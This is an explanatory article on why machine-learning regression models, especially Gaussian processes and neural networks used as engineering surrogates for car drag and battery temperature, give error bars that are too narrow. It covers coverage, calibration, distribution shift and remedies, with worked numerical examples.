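# Overconfident machine-learning predictions in safety-critical use: causes, costs and how miscalibration is detected

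## What a prediction with error bars claims

A regression model predicts a number, such as a temperature, a force or a remaining lifetime, from a set of inputs. Many machine-learning models also output an error bar, which estimates how far the prediction is likely to be from the true value. A model is overconfident when its error bars are too small for the errors it makes. Overconfidence matters most in safety-critical systems, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines as systems whose failure can harm users, the public or the environment. The report's examples include flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and radiation therapy machines.

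### Surrogate models

Engineers often use regression to build a surrogate model, a fast learned model that stands in for a slow simulation or a costly experiment. In car design, for example, an engineer may need the drag coefficient of a new body shape. This number, near 0.3 for many passenger cars, expresses air resistance independently of size and speed. The engineer can calculate it by solving the equations of airflow around the car on a computer. One high-fidelity run for a full car takes thousands of core-hours, according to *Faster by Design* (2026), a paper on a surrogate for the race-car maker Dallara, and a designer needs many runs because wings, underfloor and ride height all vary. *A Mixture of Experts Gating Network for Enhanced Surrogate Modeling* (2025) reports that simulating a single design takes hours or even days on a computing cluster, while a surrogate takes seconds or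 milliseconds.

The surrogate learns from existing simulations. The *DrivAerStar* (2025) dataset holds 12,000 of them. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 3,252 of its car shapes, all fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. Each network takes in the mesh of a car's surface and predicts air pressure and friction at every point, and adding up those forces gives the drag. On new fastbacks, the reference network, which has no error bars, missed the simulated drag by 4.4% on average. A designer can learn little from that average about the error for a particular car, which may be larger.

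The surrogate here predicts the simulator's output, not how the car behaves on the road. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) distinguishes the surrogate's error relative to the simulator from the simulator's error relative to reality. Error bars fitted to simulations account only for the first.

### Intervals, coverage and calibration

A surrogate with error bars outputs a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of the drag. This is often a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. For a normal distribution, the 95% interval runs from μ − 1.96σ to μ + 1.96σ, so a prediction of 0.295 with σ = 0.002 gives an interval from about 0.291 to 0.299.

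Engineers can't check that interval's 95% on one car, because the true value is either inside the interval or outside it. They measure coverage, the share of true values that fall inside their intervals, on held-out data (labelled cases not used in training). Calibration is broader and requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies at every level, so half the true values should fall inside the 50% intervals, nine tenths inside the 90% intervals, and so on. As Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali note in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a model can have the right coverage at one level and be miscalibrated at others. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that work on conformal prediction, a way of sizing intervals from held-out errors, uses "calibration" to mean a coverage guarantee.

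None of this measures accuracy. Take two invented drag surrogates whose errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero:

| | Standard deviation of actual errors | Stated σ | Stated 95% interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate A | 0.004 | 0.002 | μ ± 0.004 | 67% |
| Surrogate B | 0.020 | 0.020 | μ ± 0.039 | 95% |

Surrogate A is five times as accurate as B but badly overconfident. Its intervals should miss one car in twenty, but they miss one in three. B predicts poorly, though its intervals are correctly calibrated. A designer would still prefer A, because doubling its σ fixes the calibration and leaves its intervals far narrower than B's. The designer can learn that the factor is two only from A's errors on cars like those it will be used to predict.

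Real surrogate models can be overconfident. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (Jia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that predicted drag coefficients for 50 test cars with an average error of about 1.9%. Its raw 90% intervals contained only 82.4% of the true values, averaged over five training runs. A version trained on more data had a slightly smaller error and reached 84%. With 50 cars, chance alone typically moves measured coverage by about four percentage points, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

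Predictions can also have good coverage and still be nearly useless. Sharpness is the narrowness of the predictive distributions, whether or not they are calibrated. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) argued that forecasts should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn with variance 1 around a mean that changed each time. An ideal forecaster knew the current mean and issued a distribution of variance 1. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution, of variance 2, every time. Both passed the usual calibration check. Similarly, a car-design surrogate that gave every shape the same interval, wide enough to cover 95% of all cars, would be calibrated but could not help anyone choose between two designs.

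Average coverage can also hide failures on particular kinds of input. Suppose a test set has 90 fastbacks and 10 estate cars, and a model's 95% intervals contain the true drag of every fastback but of only five estates. Overall coverage is 95%, as intended, but coverage for estates is only 50%. Correct coverage for each individual input would prevent this, but Haußmann and colleagues stress that no method can achieve it in general without further assumptions about the data.

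### Where a surrogate's error comes from

Researchers usually divide uncertainty in two. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome that more data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, which more relevant data could reduce. For a model with parameters θ (in a network, its weights) and training data D, the variance of the prediction for an input x splits exactly:

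$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid D}\big(\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)\big) + \mathrm{Var}_{\theta \mid D}\big(\mathbb{E}(y \mid x, \theta)\big)$$

The aleatoric term, on the left of the plus sign, is the noise that would remain if the parameters were known exactly. The epistemic term is the spread among the predictions of all parameter settings that are plausible given the data. If three equally plausible networks predict drags of 0.290, 0.295 and 0.300, that spread has a standard deviation of about 0.004.

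Wind-tunnel measurements of one car differ slightly from run to run, so part of their uncertainty is aleatoric. A deterministic simulator returns the same drag every time for the same shape and settings. *Using Bayesian deep learning approaches for uncertainty-aware building energy surrogate models* (2020) treated its problem as free of aleatoric uncertainty for this reason. A surrogate's error against such a simulator comes entirely from too few training shapes, imperfect training, or a network that cannot represent the airflow. Some surrogates still output a "noise" variance. Tangsali and colleagues interpret theirs as the scale of whatever their model fails to reproduce rather than as physical randomness.

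If all the uncertainty is epistemic, more simulations could in theory remove it, according to the 2020 work on buildings. Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, explain why this often fails. Their surrogates are misspecified, meaning that no single setting of the parameters reproduces every training run. If a straight line is fitted to a curve, for example, a million points determine the slope almost perfectly, but the line still misses the curve. Standard Bayesian fitting, which weighs parameter settings by how well they explain the data, measures only the uncertainty about the slope. As data accumulate, the stated uncertainty shrinks towards zero while the errors remain, so the overconfidence gets worse. The result applies most directly to models with far fewer parameters than data points. Large networks often have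 more parameters than that, but Swinburne and Perez expect misspecification to affect them too when training resources are finite.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is therefore loose. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), researchers use the terms in different ways, partly because they try to cover many concepts with two words. The distinction also depends on the model. A die roll is random in a model that ignores the motion of the hand, but predictable, in principle, in one that tracks it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further and constructs a case with no randomness in which no amount of data from the conditions of use reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation of another kind removes it. Aerodynamicists know a milder version of this problem. Adding ten thousand more fastbacks to the training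 data may barely improve a network's predictions of the wake behind an estate car, while adding a few simulated estates may improve them considerably.

### Three distances from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested models at three degrees of shift on seven engineering datasets.

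- **In distribution.** New inputs resemble the training inputs. The researchers produced this situation by splitting one pool of data at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing.
- **Overlapping shift.** New inputs crowd towards one end of the range, but the training data still include some like them. A power plant that faces more hot days than before is in this position. An engineer can compensate by giving more weight to the held-out cases that resemble the new ones. In the benchmark's power-plant data, an hour one standard deviation hotter than average should count about 4.5 times as much as an average hour.
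- **Extrapolation.** New inputs lie beyond the training range. Here the models learned from the coolest 75% of the plant's hours and had to predict the hottest 25%. No training case resembles the new ones, so there is nothing to give extra weight to.

Two of the seven datasets include a different kind of hard case, in which the inputs still look familiar but their relation to the output has changed. In one, an engine develops a kind of fault that was absent from training. In the other, an air-quality sensor ages and enters its first winter. Reweighting the inputs cannot correct for such a change.

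Good calibration in distribution implies little about calibration in extrapolation. Two possible laws of airflow could agree on every fastback and disagree on every estate. The training and held-out data, all from fastbacks, would be identical under both laws, as would any calibration check that used them, yet the surrogate's errors on estates would differ. According to Lawal and colleagues, calibration data from the training range carry no information about errors beyond it, and no method that learns only from such data can guarantee coverage there. The intervals may still be right, through luck or sound physical assumptions in the model, but the check is not evidence that they will be. Most comparisons of regression methods use random splits, which measure only the in-distribution case.

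The reference network that Tangsali and colleagues trained on fastback cars mispredicted drag by an average of 4.4% on new fastbacks and 9.7% on estates. If its predictions had carried 95% intervals that were perfectly calibrated on fastbacks and kept the same relative width on estates, coverage on estates would have been about 63%, assuming normally distributed errors centred on zero. On notchbacks, which have a distinct boot and, like estates, were absent from training, the average error was 4.0%, no worse than on fastbacks. An unfamiliar label is therefore a poor guide to how far an input lies from the training data. Measuring that distance directly is also hard, because in data with very many dimensions every input lies far from every other, as the National Academies observe of camera and radar data.

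### Too wide and too narrow

Suppose a design passes without a full simulation whenever the top of its 95% interval lies below a drag limit of 0.300. Surrogate A predicts 0.295 with a stated σ of 0.002, so the interval ends at 0.299 and the design passes. The chance that the true drag exceeds the limit is 0.6% based on the stated σ, but 11% based on A's actual errors. A correct interval would have ended at 0.303, and the engineer would have run the simulation. The engineer would also have run it if σ had been far too large, say 0.008, so the oversized interval would have added no computation in this case. For a design comfortably below the limit, it would have wasted thousands of core-hours on a simulation.

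*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) says "Safety is asymmetric." Intervals that are too narrow expose whoever plans with them to risks they have not counted, while intervals that are too wide only give up sharpness. Jia and colleagues built the same preference into their correction for drag intervals, which can widen an interval but never shrink it, because the intervals help decide which cars need another simulation. But if the intervals are so wide that a surrogate sends every design back to the simulator, the surrogate saves no time. Acting cautiously also requires a safe fallback. A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object can slow down and leave more room, but not every system has such an option.

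In car design, if a bad shape passes, a later simulation or wind-tunnel test will probably expose it, and engineers will have to redo some of the design. When an engineer relies on a prediction to take an action that nobody can undo, no later test can correct the mistake, and an engineer who believed the risk was 0.6% has in fact accepted a risk of 11%.

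## Theory: why Gaussian process error bars can be too narrow

Many surrogate models are Gaussian processes, a type of regression model with an explicit formula for its error bars. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, list monitoring gas in mines and assessing lithium-ion batteries among the strategic and safety-critical uses of Gaussian processes. When an error bar is too narrow, the formula helps to show which assumption caused the problem. Often the cause is the choice of kernel, a function that describes how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related.

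### From kernel to error bar

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. In car design, each function could be one way in which drag depends on the angle of a rear spoiler. The engineer starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each function is before any simulation. It consists of a mean, often zero once the engineer has subtracted the average drag, and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs x and x′. A popular choice is the squared-exponential kernel, which many papers call the Gaussian kernel:

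$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The prior standard deviation s, or scale, is the typical distance of the outputs from the mean. The length scale ℓ controls how quickly the correlation between outputs falls as their inputs move apart. The correlation is 0.61 for inputs one length scale apart and 0.01 for inputs three length scales apart.

The engineer then simulates the drag at N angles. Functions that disagree with the results drop out, and the remaining ones form the posterior. At a new input x, the posterior is a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

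$$\mu(x) = k_x^\top K^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top K^{-1} k_x$$

Here y is the vector of the N simulated outputs, K is the N × N matrix of covariances between the training inputs, and k_x is the vector of covariances between x and each training input. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the simulated outputs. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus the part that the training runs account for. The posterior variance is zero at a training input, because a deterministic simulator would return the same output again. If the data are noisy, the engineer adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K.

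### Error bars that ignore the outputs

The outputs y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. With a fixed kernel, the error bars therefore depend on where the engineer ran the simulator, not on the results. An engineer who finds that drag barely changes over ten angles gets the same error bars as one who finds that it jumps erratically. A mistake in the kernel carries over to the intervals, and surprising data do not correct it.

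One observation is enough to see the effect. With s = 1 and a noise-free observation at 0, the posterior variance under the squared-exponential kernel is 1 − exp(−x²/ℓ²). At a distance of 1, the standard deviation is about 0.32 if ℓ = 3 and about 0.99 if ℓ = 0.5. Suppose that the true function is a random draw from the prior with ℓ = 0.5. An engineer who chose ℓ = 3 would then do much worse than one who chose correctly:

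| Length scale in the kernel | Weight on the observed value | Stated standard deviation | Typical actual error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 95% |
| 3 (too long) | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.28 | 38% |

The long length scale makes the error bar a third of the right size. It also makes the error larger, because the prediction is close to an observed value that is nearly irrelevant at that distance. Together, these effects make the typical error four times the stated standard deviation.

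### Fitting the scale

Engineers bring the outputs back in by fitting the kernel to the data. The most common method, maximum likelihood, picks the kernel parameters under which the observed outputs are most probable. For the scale this gives a simple formula. If C is the covariance matrix of the training inputs for s = 1, the fitted scale ŝ satisfies

$$\hat{s}^2 = \frac{y^\top C^{-1} y}{N}$$

The fitted scale also has a more intuitive form, which Karvonen (2021) uses in *Estimation of the Scale Parameter for a Misspecified Gaussian Process Model*. With s = 1, the model predicts each training output from the ones before it. Dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation gives a standardised residual. The fitted scale is the root mean square of these residuals, or z-RMS, which is about 1 if the error bars at s = 1 were the right size. For example, with ℓ = 3 and outputs of 1 at both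 x = 0 and x = 1, the fitted scale is 0.72. If the second output is −1 instead, the fitted scale is 4.3, and every error bar is six times as wide as in the first case.

Karvonen and colleagues asked how well this works when the rest of the kernel is wrong. They considered a fixed function f with noise-free observations and let the number of observations N grow. By their definition, a model is asymptotically overconfident at x if

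$$\frac{|f(x)-\mu(x)|}{\hat{s}\,\sigma_1(x)} \to \infty \quad \text{as } N \to \infty,$$

where σ₁ is the posterior standard deviation for s = 1. The error then outgrows the error bar, so an interval at any fixed level, even 99.9%, eventually misses the true value.

Their main result is that the ratio can grow at most in proportion to √N for a broad class of functions. These functions form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space and are somewhat smoother than typical draws from the prior. Each has a norm ‖f‖, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply on the scale of the kernel. The proof takes three steps:

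1. The error at x is never more than ‖f‖σ₁(x). Safe Bayesian optimisation, which chooses experiments one by one while trying to avoid dangerous ones, commonly relies on bounds of this kind.
2. The fitted scale equals the norm of the posterior mean divided by √N. That norm cannot exceed ‖f‖, and it does not fall to zero, so ŝ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.
3. Dividing the error bound by the stated deviation leaves ‖f‖/ŝ, which grows like √N.

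The ratio of the true error to the stated standard deviation can therefore grow at most on the order of √N, where N is the number of simulations. Going from 100 to 10,000 simulations raises this bound tenfold.

A fixed scale can perform far worse than a fitted one if f is rougher than the kernel implies. Let α be the smoothness of the kernel and β that of the function, both measured roughly in derivatives, and let d be the number of inputs. With a fixed scale, the bound on the ratio grows like N^((α−β)/d). Karvonen and colleagues write out this result for estimates of the function's integral. With a fitted scale, the large residuals of a rough function increase ŝ, and the bound grows like √N times a power of log N. For one input, α = 4 and β = 2, going from 100 to 10,000 simulations multiplies the fixed-scale bound by 10,000 and the fitted-scale bound by about 20.

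This protection has a drawback, because the shrinking of ŝ makes overconfidence possible for the smoother functions in the three-step proof. A fixed scale s would have always kept the ratio below ‖f‖/s. Wang (2020), in *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function*, studied the same functions and proved that noise-free intervals with a maximum-likelihood variance are unreliable, under a formal definition of reliability. Wang also found that with noisy data, an engineer cannot have both reliable intervals and the most accurate predictor.

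All the bounds from Karvonen and colleagues are upper limits, so actual behaviour may be better. They proved that the intervals eventually become too wide for sufficiently smooth functions. They also estimated the integrals of six functions of different roughness from up to 256 points. Overconfidence seemed to appear for the two roughest functions, though apparently more slowly than the bound allows.

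Later work on the fitted scale is also fairly encouraging. Karvonen replaced the fixed function with a random one rougher than the model assumes, and showed that fitting the scale makes the variance shrink at the correct rate on average. In *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation*, Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023) compared maximum likelihood with cross-validation, which chooses the scale that best predicts each observation from all the others. They proved that, for one simple kernel, cross-validation can give well-calibrated intervals for a wider range of functions. In their example of a smooth function, the maximum-likelihood intervals were too cautious, at nearly twice the width of the cross-validated ones.

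The theorem of Karvonen and colleagues covers only the scale, but engineers usually fit length scales as well. It describes growth rates as N increases, so an engineer cannot use it to check whether the intervals from 200 simulations are right. It applies to noise-free data and, for functions rougher than the kernel, also requires training inputs that cover the whole region of interest fairly evenly. A training set of fastbacks does not meet that requirement if the surrogate must also predict the drag of estates.

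### Far from the training data

Gaussian processes have a reputation for giving suitably wide error bars on unfamiliar inputs. As x moves away from all the training inputs, the covariances in k_x fall to zero, so the posterior mean returns to the prior mean and the posterior standard deviation rises to s.

This is a safeguard only if s and ℓ are right. The posterior standard deviation can never exceed s. Suppose that the fastbacks in a training set have drag coefficients around 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that the fitted s is also 0.01. For a car unlike any of them, the 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.30. If the car's true drag coefficient is 0.32, it lies four standard deviations from the prediction, even though the model's uncertainty is at its maximum. The interval is too narrow because s was fitted to fastbacks, which may vary less in drag than other cars do.

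The length scale ℓ determines how far from the data the error bars return to their prior width. After one observation, the standard deviation reaches 95% of s at a distance of about 1.5ℓ, which is 0.76 for ℓ = 0.5 and 4.6 for ℓ = 3. If the correct length scale is 0.5 but the model uses 3, its error bars are too narrow between those two distances, where they should already be close to their prior width.

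With the squared-exponential kernel there is a further problem, which Karvonen and Oates (2026) describe in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*. Functions drawn from this kernel are analytic, which means that their values on any small stretch determine them everywhere. Under that assumption, a dense cluster of observations reveals the whole function, so the error bars shrink even where there are no data. For one input and n noise-free observations anywhere in an interval of length L, Karvonen and Oates proved that the posterior variance throughout the interval, for s = 1, is at most

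$$2\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,L}{\ell}\right)^{2n}\frac{1}{n!}$$

This bound does not depend on where the observations are. On an interval from 0 to 1 with a length scale of 1, a single observation at 0.1 leaves a standard deviation of 0.75 at 1. Ten observations crowded between 0 and 0.1 reduce it to 0.024 or less, although none of them is any closer to 1. The standard deviation still returns to its prior value far enough from the data, but that distance grows as the engineer collects more data in one place.

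Real simulations rarely justify such an assumption. Air can suddenly detach from a spoiler as its angle increases, and drag at small angles is then a poor predictor of drag at large ones. Fitting the length scale does not solve the problem. A shorter length scale makes the error bars shrink more slowly, but they still shrink at the same rate in the gap as among the data. Rescaling the kernel does not help for the same reason.

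Karvonen and Oates recommend the Matérn family of kernels instead. A Matérn kernel has a smoothness parameter ν, and functions drawn from it have roughly ν derivatives. They consider ν = 3/2 or 5/2 a reasonable default. With a Matérn kernel, the posterior variance at a point can vanish only if training inputs come arbitrarily close to that point. Matérn models can still be overconfident, but much less severely, and fitting their parameters often corrects this.

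The case against the squared-exponential kernel is weaker when the data are noisy. The variance still tends to zero everywhere as data accumulate in one region, but Karvonen and Oates have no result on how fast, and they call the kernel "far less dangerous" with noisy data. Even noise-free applications usually include a little artificial noise, because rounding errors can overwhelm the calculation with as few as eight observations. Some software packages add a small noise variance by default, which also keeps the error bars from shrinking quite as far. Still, surrogates of deterministic simulators are close to the noise-free case, and Karvonen and Oates name GPy and scikit-learn as popular packages that use this kernel by default.

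### How well data determine the length scale

A length scale that is too long produces overconfidence, and recent theory does not guarantee that fitting will avoid one. Pramanick and Karvonen (2026), in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, studied the squared-exponential kernel with one input and noise-free data, and proved lower bounds on the length scale fitted by maximum likelihood and by cross-validation. If the function is band-limited, meaning it has no oscillations above some frequency, the fitted length scale grows without limit, at least as fast as √(log n) for n observations.

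That growth is slow, since going from 100 to 10,000 observations raises √(log n) by only 41%. It may also be appropriate, because a band-limited function is smoother than the kernel at any length scale, so a longer one may suit it. But lower bounds only rule out estimates that are too short, which would make the error bars too wide. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too long, which makes them too narrow, and Pramanick and Karvonen could not prove upper bounds with their methods. Their experiments were reassuring for functions made of a few smooth bumps. With 10 to 100 observations, the estimates approached the largest length scale compatible with the function under the theory. These experiments needed arithmetic with up to 1,408 bits of precision, compared with 64 in ordinary software.

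The length scale is hard to learn even when the kernel is correct. In *Sharp Asymptotic Theory of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Processes* (2026), Pramanick and Karvonen show that, for noisy data from a true Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, the error in the fitted length scale falls like (log n / log log n)^(−(d+2)/2), where n is the number of observations and d the number of inputs. With one input, going from a thousand observations to a million reduces that quantity by a factor of only about 1.8. An engineer with a few hundred simulations should therefore expect considerable uncertainty about the length scale.

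Smoothness is even harder to estimate, and engineers often do not fit it. *Kriging measure-valued data with sparse observations* (2025), on nuclear safety studies, describes the usual procedure as fixing the smoothness of a Matérn kernel in advance, then fitting the scale and length scale by maximum likelihood.

### Plugging in one kernel or averaging over many

After fitting, engineers usually put the single best values of s and ℓ into the variance formula as if they were exact. The resulting error bars reflect uncertainty about the function given that kernel, but not uncertainty about the kernel. They can therefore be too narrow even if the true kernel belongs to the family the engineer considered.

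The standard remedy is to average over kernels. The engineer puts a prior on the parameters, weights each setting by how probable it makes the data, and combines the predictions. In the earlier example, a single observation at 0 is equally probable for any length scale, so it cannot distinguish ℓ = 0.5 from ℓ = 3. Suppose the engineer considers the two equally likely and observes a value of 1 there. At a distance of 1 from the observation, the two kernels predict 0.14 and 0.95. Averaging their variances and adding the variance between their predictions gives a standard deviation of 0.84, compared with 0.32 for ℓ = 3 alone.

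Averaging over the scale s alone makes less difference. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a conventional prior on s turns the normal distribution into a Student's t distribution with N degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. The 95% interval is then 31% wider than the plug-in interval for 5 observations, but only 2.5% wider for 50. The two intervals become indistinguishable as N grows, so the same √N limit on overconfidence applies to both.

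Averaging over length scales is harder in practice because the calculation has no simple formula. Pramanick and Karvonen note that using a prior over kernel parameters is often intractable, both computationally and theoretically. The resulting intervals also depend on the prior, most of all when data are scarce. An engineer whose prior gives almost no weight to short length scales will get nearly the same narrow intervals as one who plugs in a single long length scale.

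Averaging also covers only the kernels in the chosen family. If every candidate is a squared-exponential kernel, which is analytic, a mixture of them cannot represent a function with a sudden jump. *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) makes a similar point about corrections to the plug-in variance. Under its assumptions, the contribution from parameter uncertainty shrinks toward zero in proportion to 1/n, while an error in the assumed smoothness can matter however much data the engineer collects. A correction that accounts only for uncertain parameters therefore helps most with small datasets and can miss the main source of overconfidence with large ones.

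## Theory: why neural networks understate their uncertainty

A Gaussian process has a formula for its error bars, but an ordinary neural network outputs only a prediction. To get error bars, engineers train the network to output a variance as well, compare the predictions of several networks, or put a probability distribution over the network's weights. All three methods can give error bars that are too narrow, for different reasons.

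### Variance collapse

A mean-variance network, which Nix and Weigend proposed in 1994, has two outputs for each input x: a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Engineers usually train both by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the stated normal distributions make the training outputs improbable. Apart from a constant, a training point with output y adds this amount to the loss:

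$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{\sigma^2(x)}\right]$$

The first term penalises wide error bars, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to the error bars. Training adjusts the outputs in the direction opposite to these gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 - (y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

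The gradient of the loss with respect to the variance is zero when σ² equals the squared error, so training moves the predicted variance towards the squared error on the training data. A large network can fit every training point exactly, even when the data are noisy. As the error at a point approaches zero, the gradient approaches 1/(2σ²). This is positive for any σ², so each training step reduces the variance. The gradient also grows as σ² shrinks, so the variance falls faster as training continues.

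*Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg, 2019) attributes the problem to a lack of information, since one observation cannot determine both a mean and a variance. If a training input has no close neighbours, the network can fit the mean to the single observed output and estimate a variance near zero.

Suppose a surrogate predicts the temperature of a battery cell with a typical error of 0.1 °C on its training data and 0.3 °C on new inputs. If the stated σ matches the training errors, it is 0.1 °C. The z-RMS on new inputs is then 3, and the 95% intervals cover only about 49% of the true values, assuming normally distributed errors centred on zero. The mistake is not visible in the training loss, which averages −1.80 per point with σ = 0.1 °C and −1.15 with the correct σ of 0.3 °C (lower is better). On new inputs, the loss averages 2.20 with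 σ = 0.1 °C and −0.70 with σ = 0.3 °C. If further training reduces the training error and the stated σ to 0.01 °C but leaves the error on new inputs unchanged, coverage falls to about 5%.

In *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) showed that the training problem has no proper solution without a penalty that limits the network's flexibility. If a very flexible network fits even one training point exactly, its predicted variance there can fall towards zero without limit. They varied two penalties, one on the mean and one on the variance. With too little penalty on the mean, the predicted mean passes through the training points and the variance vanishes. With too much, the mean can become a flat line, and a lightly penalised variance then matches each training error as if the whole pattern were noise. Good fits lie between these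 extremes, but the change from one failure to the other can be abrupt.

The same loss can also make error bars too wide. Because the gradient for the mean is divided by the predicted variance σ², points where that variance is large have little influence on the predicted mean. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network on a sine curve with very little noise. The network learned the curve in 100,000 updates with squared error, but still missed part of it after 10 million with the log-likelihood. In the second case, it had fitted one stretch first and predicted a large variance elsewhere, so the remaining points then had little influence.

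Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by σ^(2β), which is treated as a constant when computing gradients. Setting β to 0 gives the usual loss, and setting it to 1 gives the predicted mean the same gradient as squared error. They found that 0.5 was generally the best compromise. The weighting makes badly fitted points count for more, but it does not prevent the predicted variance from collapsing, because the variance gradient is still zero only when σ² equals the squared training error.

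Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, measured collapse on 13 prediction tasks: ten properties of small molecules, the age of people in photographs, house prices, and the release year of songs. They trained mean-variance networks by four methods, including β-NLL, then multiplied each network's variances by a single factor fitted on held-out data. For networks trained with the standard loss, this rescaling lowered the average loss on new photographs from 27.4 to 3.37. For one molecular property, the energy of the lowest unoccupied orbital, the average loss fell from 212 to −2.28. These drops imply that the z-RMS had been roughly 7 for the photographs and 20 for the orbital energy, though repeated training runs differed considerably.

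The variance does not always collapse. The factor made little difference for house prices and songs, probably because Jordahn and colleagues stopped training there before the networks fitted the training points closely. They also saw none of the poor mean predictions that Seitzer and colleagues described, as long as training continued until the mean stopped improving. Even collapsed variances were often larger where the errors were larger, so rescaling them by a single factor could correct most of the miscalibration. After rescaling, the standard network's 95% intervals covered 95.8% of the true values on average across the tasks. Its 99% intervals covered 98.0%, missing twice as many values as intended.

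To keep training errors from influencing the variance, Jordahn and colleagues train a network to predict only the mean, freeze it, and then fit a simple variance function to its errors on held-out data. In the battery example, σ would be about 0.3 °C instead of 0.1 °C. The method had the lowest loss on 10 of the 13 tasks, although its competitors could use the same held-out data for rescaling. For one molecular property, it beat them with only 200 held-out molecules, compared with 110,000 in the training set. Jordahn and colleagues prefer this method to the penalties that Wong-Toi and colleagues studied, because tuning penalties is often impractical for very large networks. A penalty on the mean may also reduce accuracy, since predictions for new inputs can keep improving after a network has fitted every training point.

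Like any correction based on held-out data, however, this one is reliable only for similar inputs.

### Errors that all the networks share

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks and see how much they disagree. In a deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017, each network starts from different random weights. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the M means, and its variance has two parts:

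$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2$$

Engineers interpret the average of the variances that the networks in a deep ensemble output as aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of the networks' predictions as epistemic uncertainty. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), benchmarks have made deep ensembles the usual standard of comparison, but their advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

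Disagreement between networks can reveal only the errors that differ between them. Let the error of network m at some input be b + d_m, where b is the same for all the networks and d_m varies independently with mean zero and standard deviation s. Averaging M networks reduces the varying part but does not change b, so the expected squared error of the ensemble is b² + s²/M. The variance between the networks' predictions is about s² and does not depend on b.

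Suppose that five networks predict the battery temperature with a shared bias of 0.3 °C and a spread of 0.1 °C. If the spread is the only stated uncertainty, the 95% interval extends about 0.2 °C on either side of the average prediction and misses the true value about 99% of the time. If the shared error instead varies from input to input, with a typical size of 0.3 °C and an average of zero, the interval contains the true value about 48% of the time. Adding 95 more networks would make the average more stable but would not reduce the shared 0.3 °C error.

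The formula also shows why an ensemble can be underconfident on familiar inputs. With no shared error, averaging five networks reduces the typical error to 0.045 °C, less than half of the stated 0.1 °C. The ensemble becomes overconfident only when the shared error exceeds about 0.09 °C. If the shared error is small for fastbacks and large for estates, the same ensemble can be underconfident on fastbacks and badly overconfident on estates.

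The networks share errors because they usually have the same architecture, penalties and training data. If the training set contains no estate cars, every network has to extrapolate from the same fastbacks, and they may not err in different directions. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the spread in their predictions comes only from randomness in training. It compared this with the spread when the training data are also resampled, and training randomness appeared to account for most of the total. That helps to explain why ensembles work as well as they do. But resampling fastbacks does not produce estates, so neither kind of spread would expose an error caused by the lack of estates.

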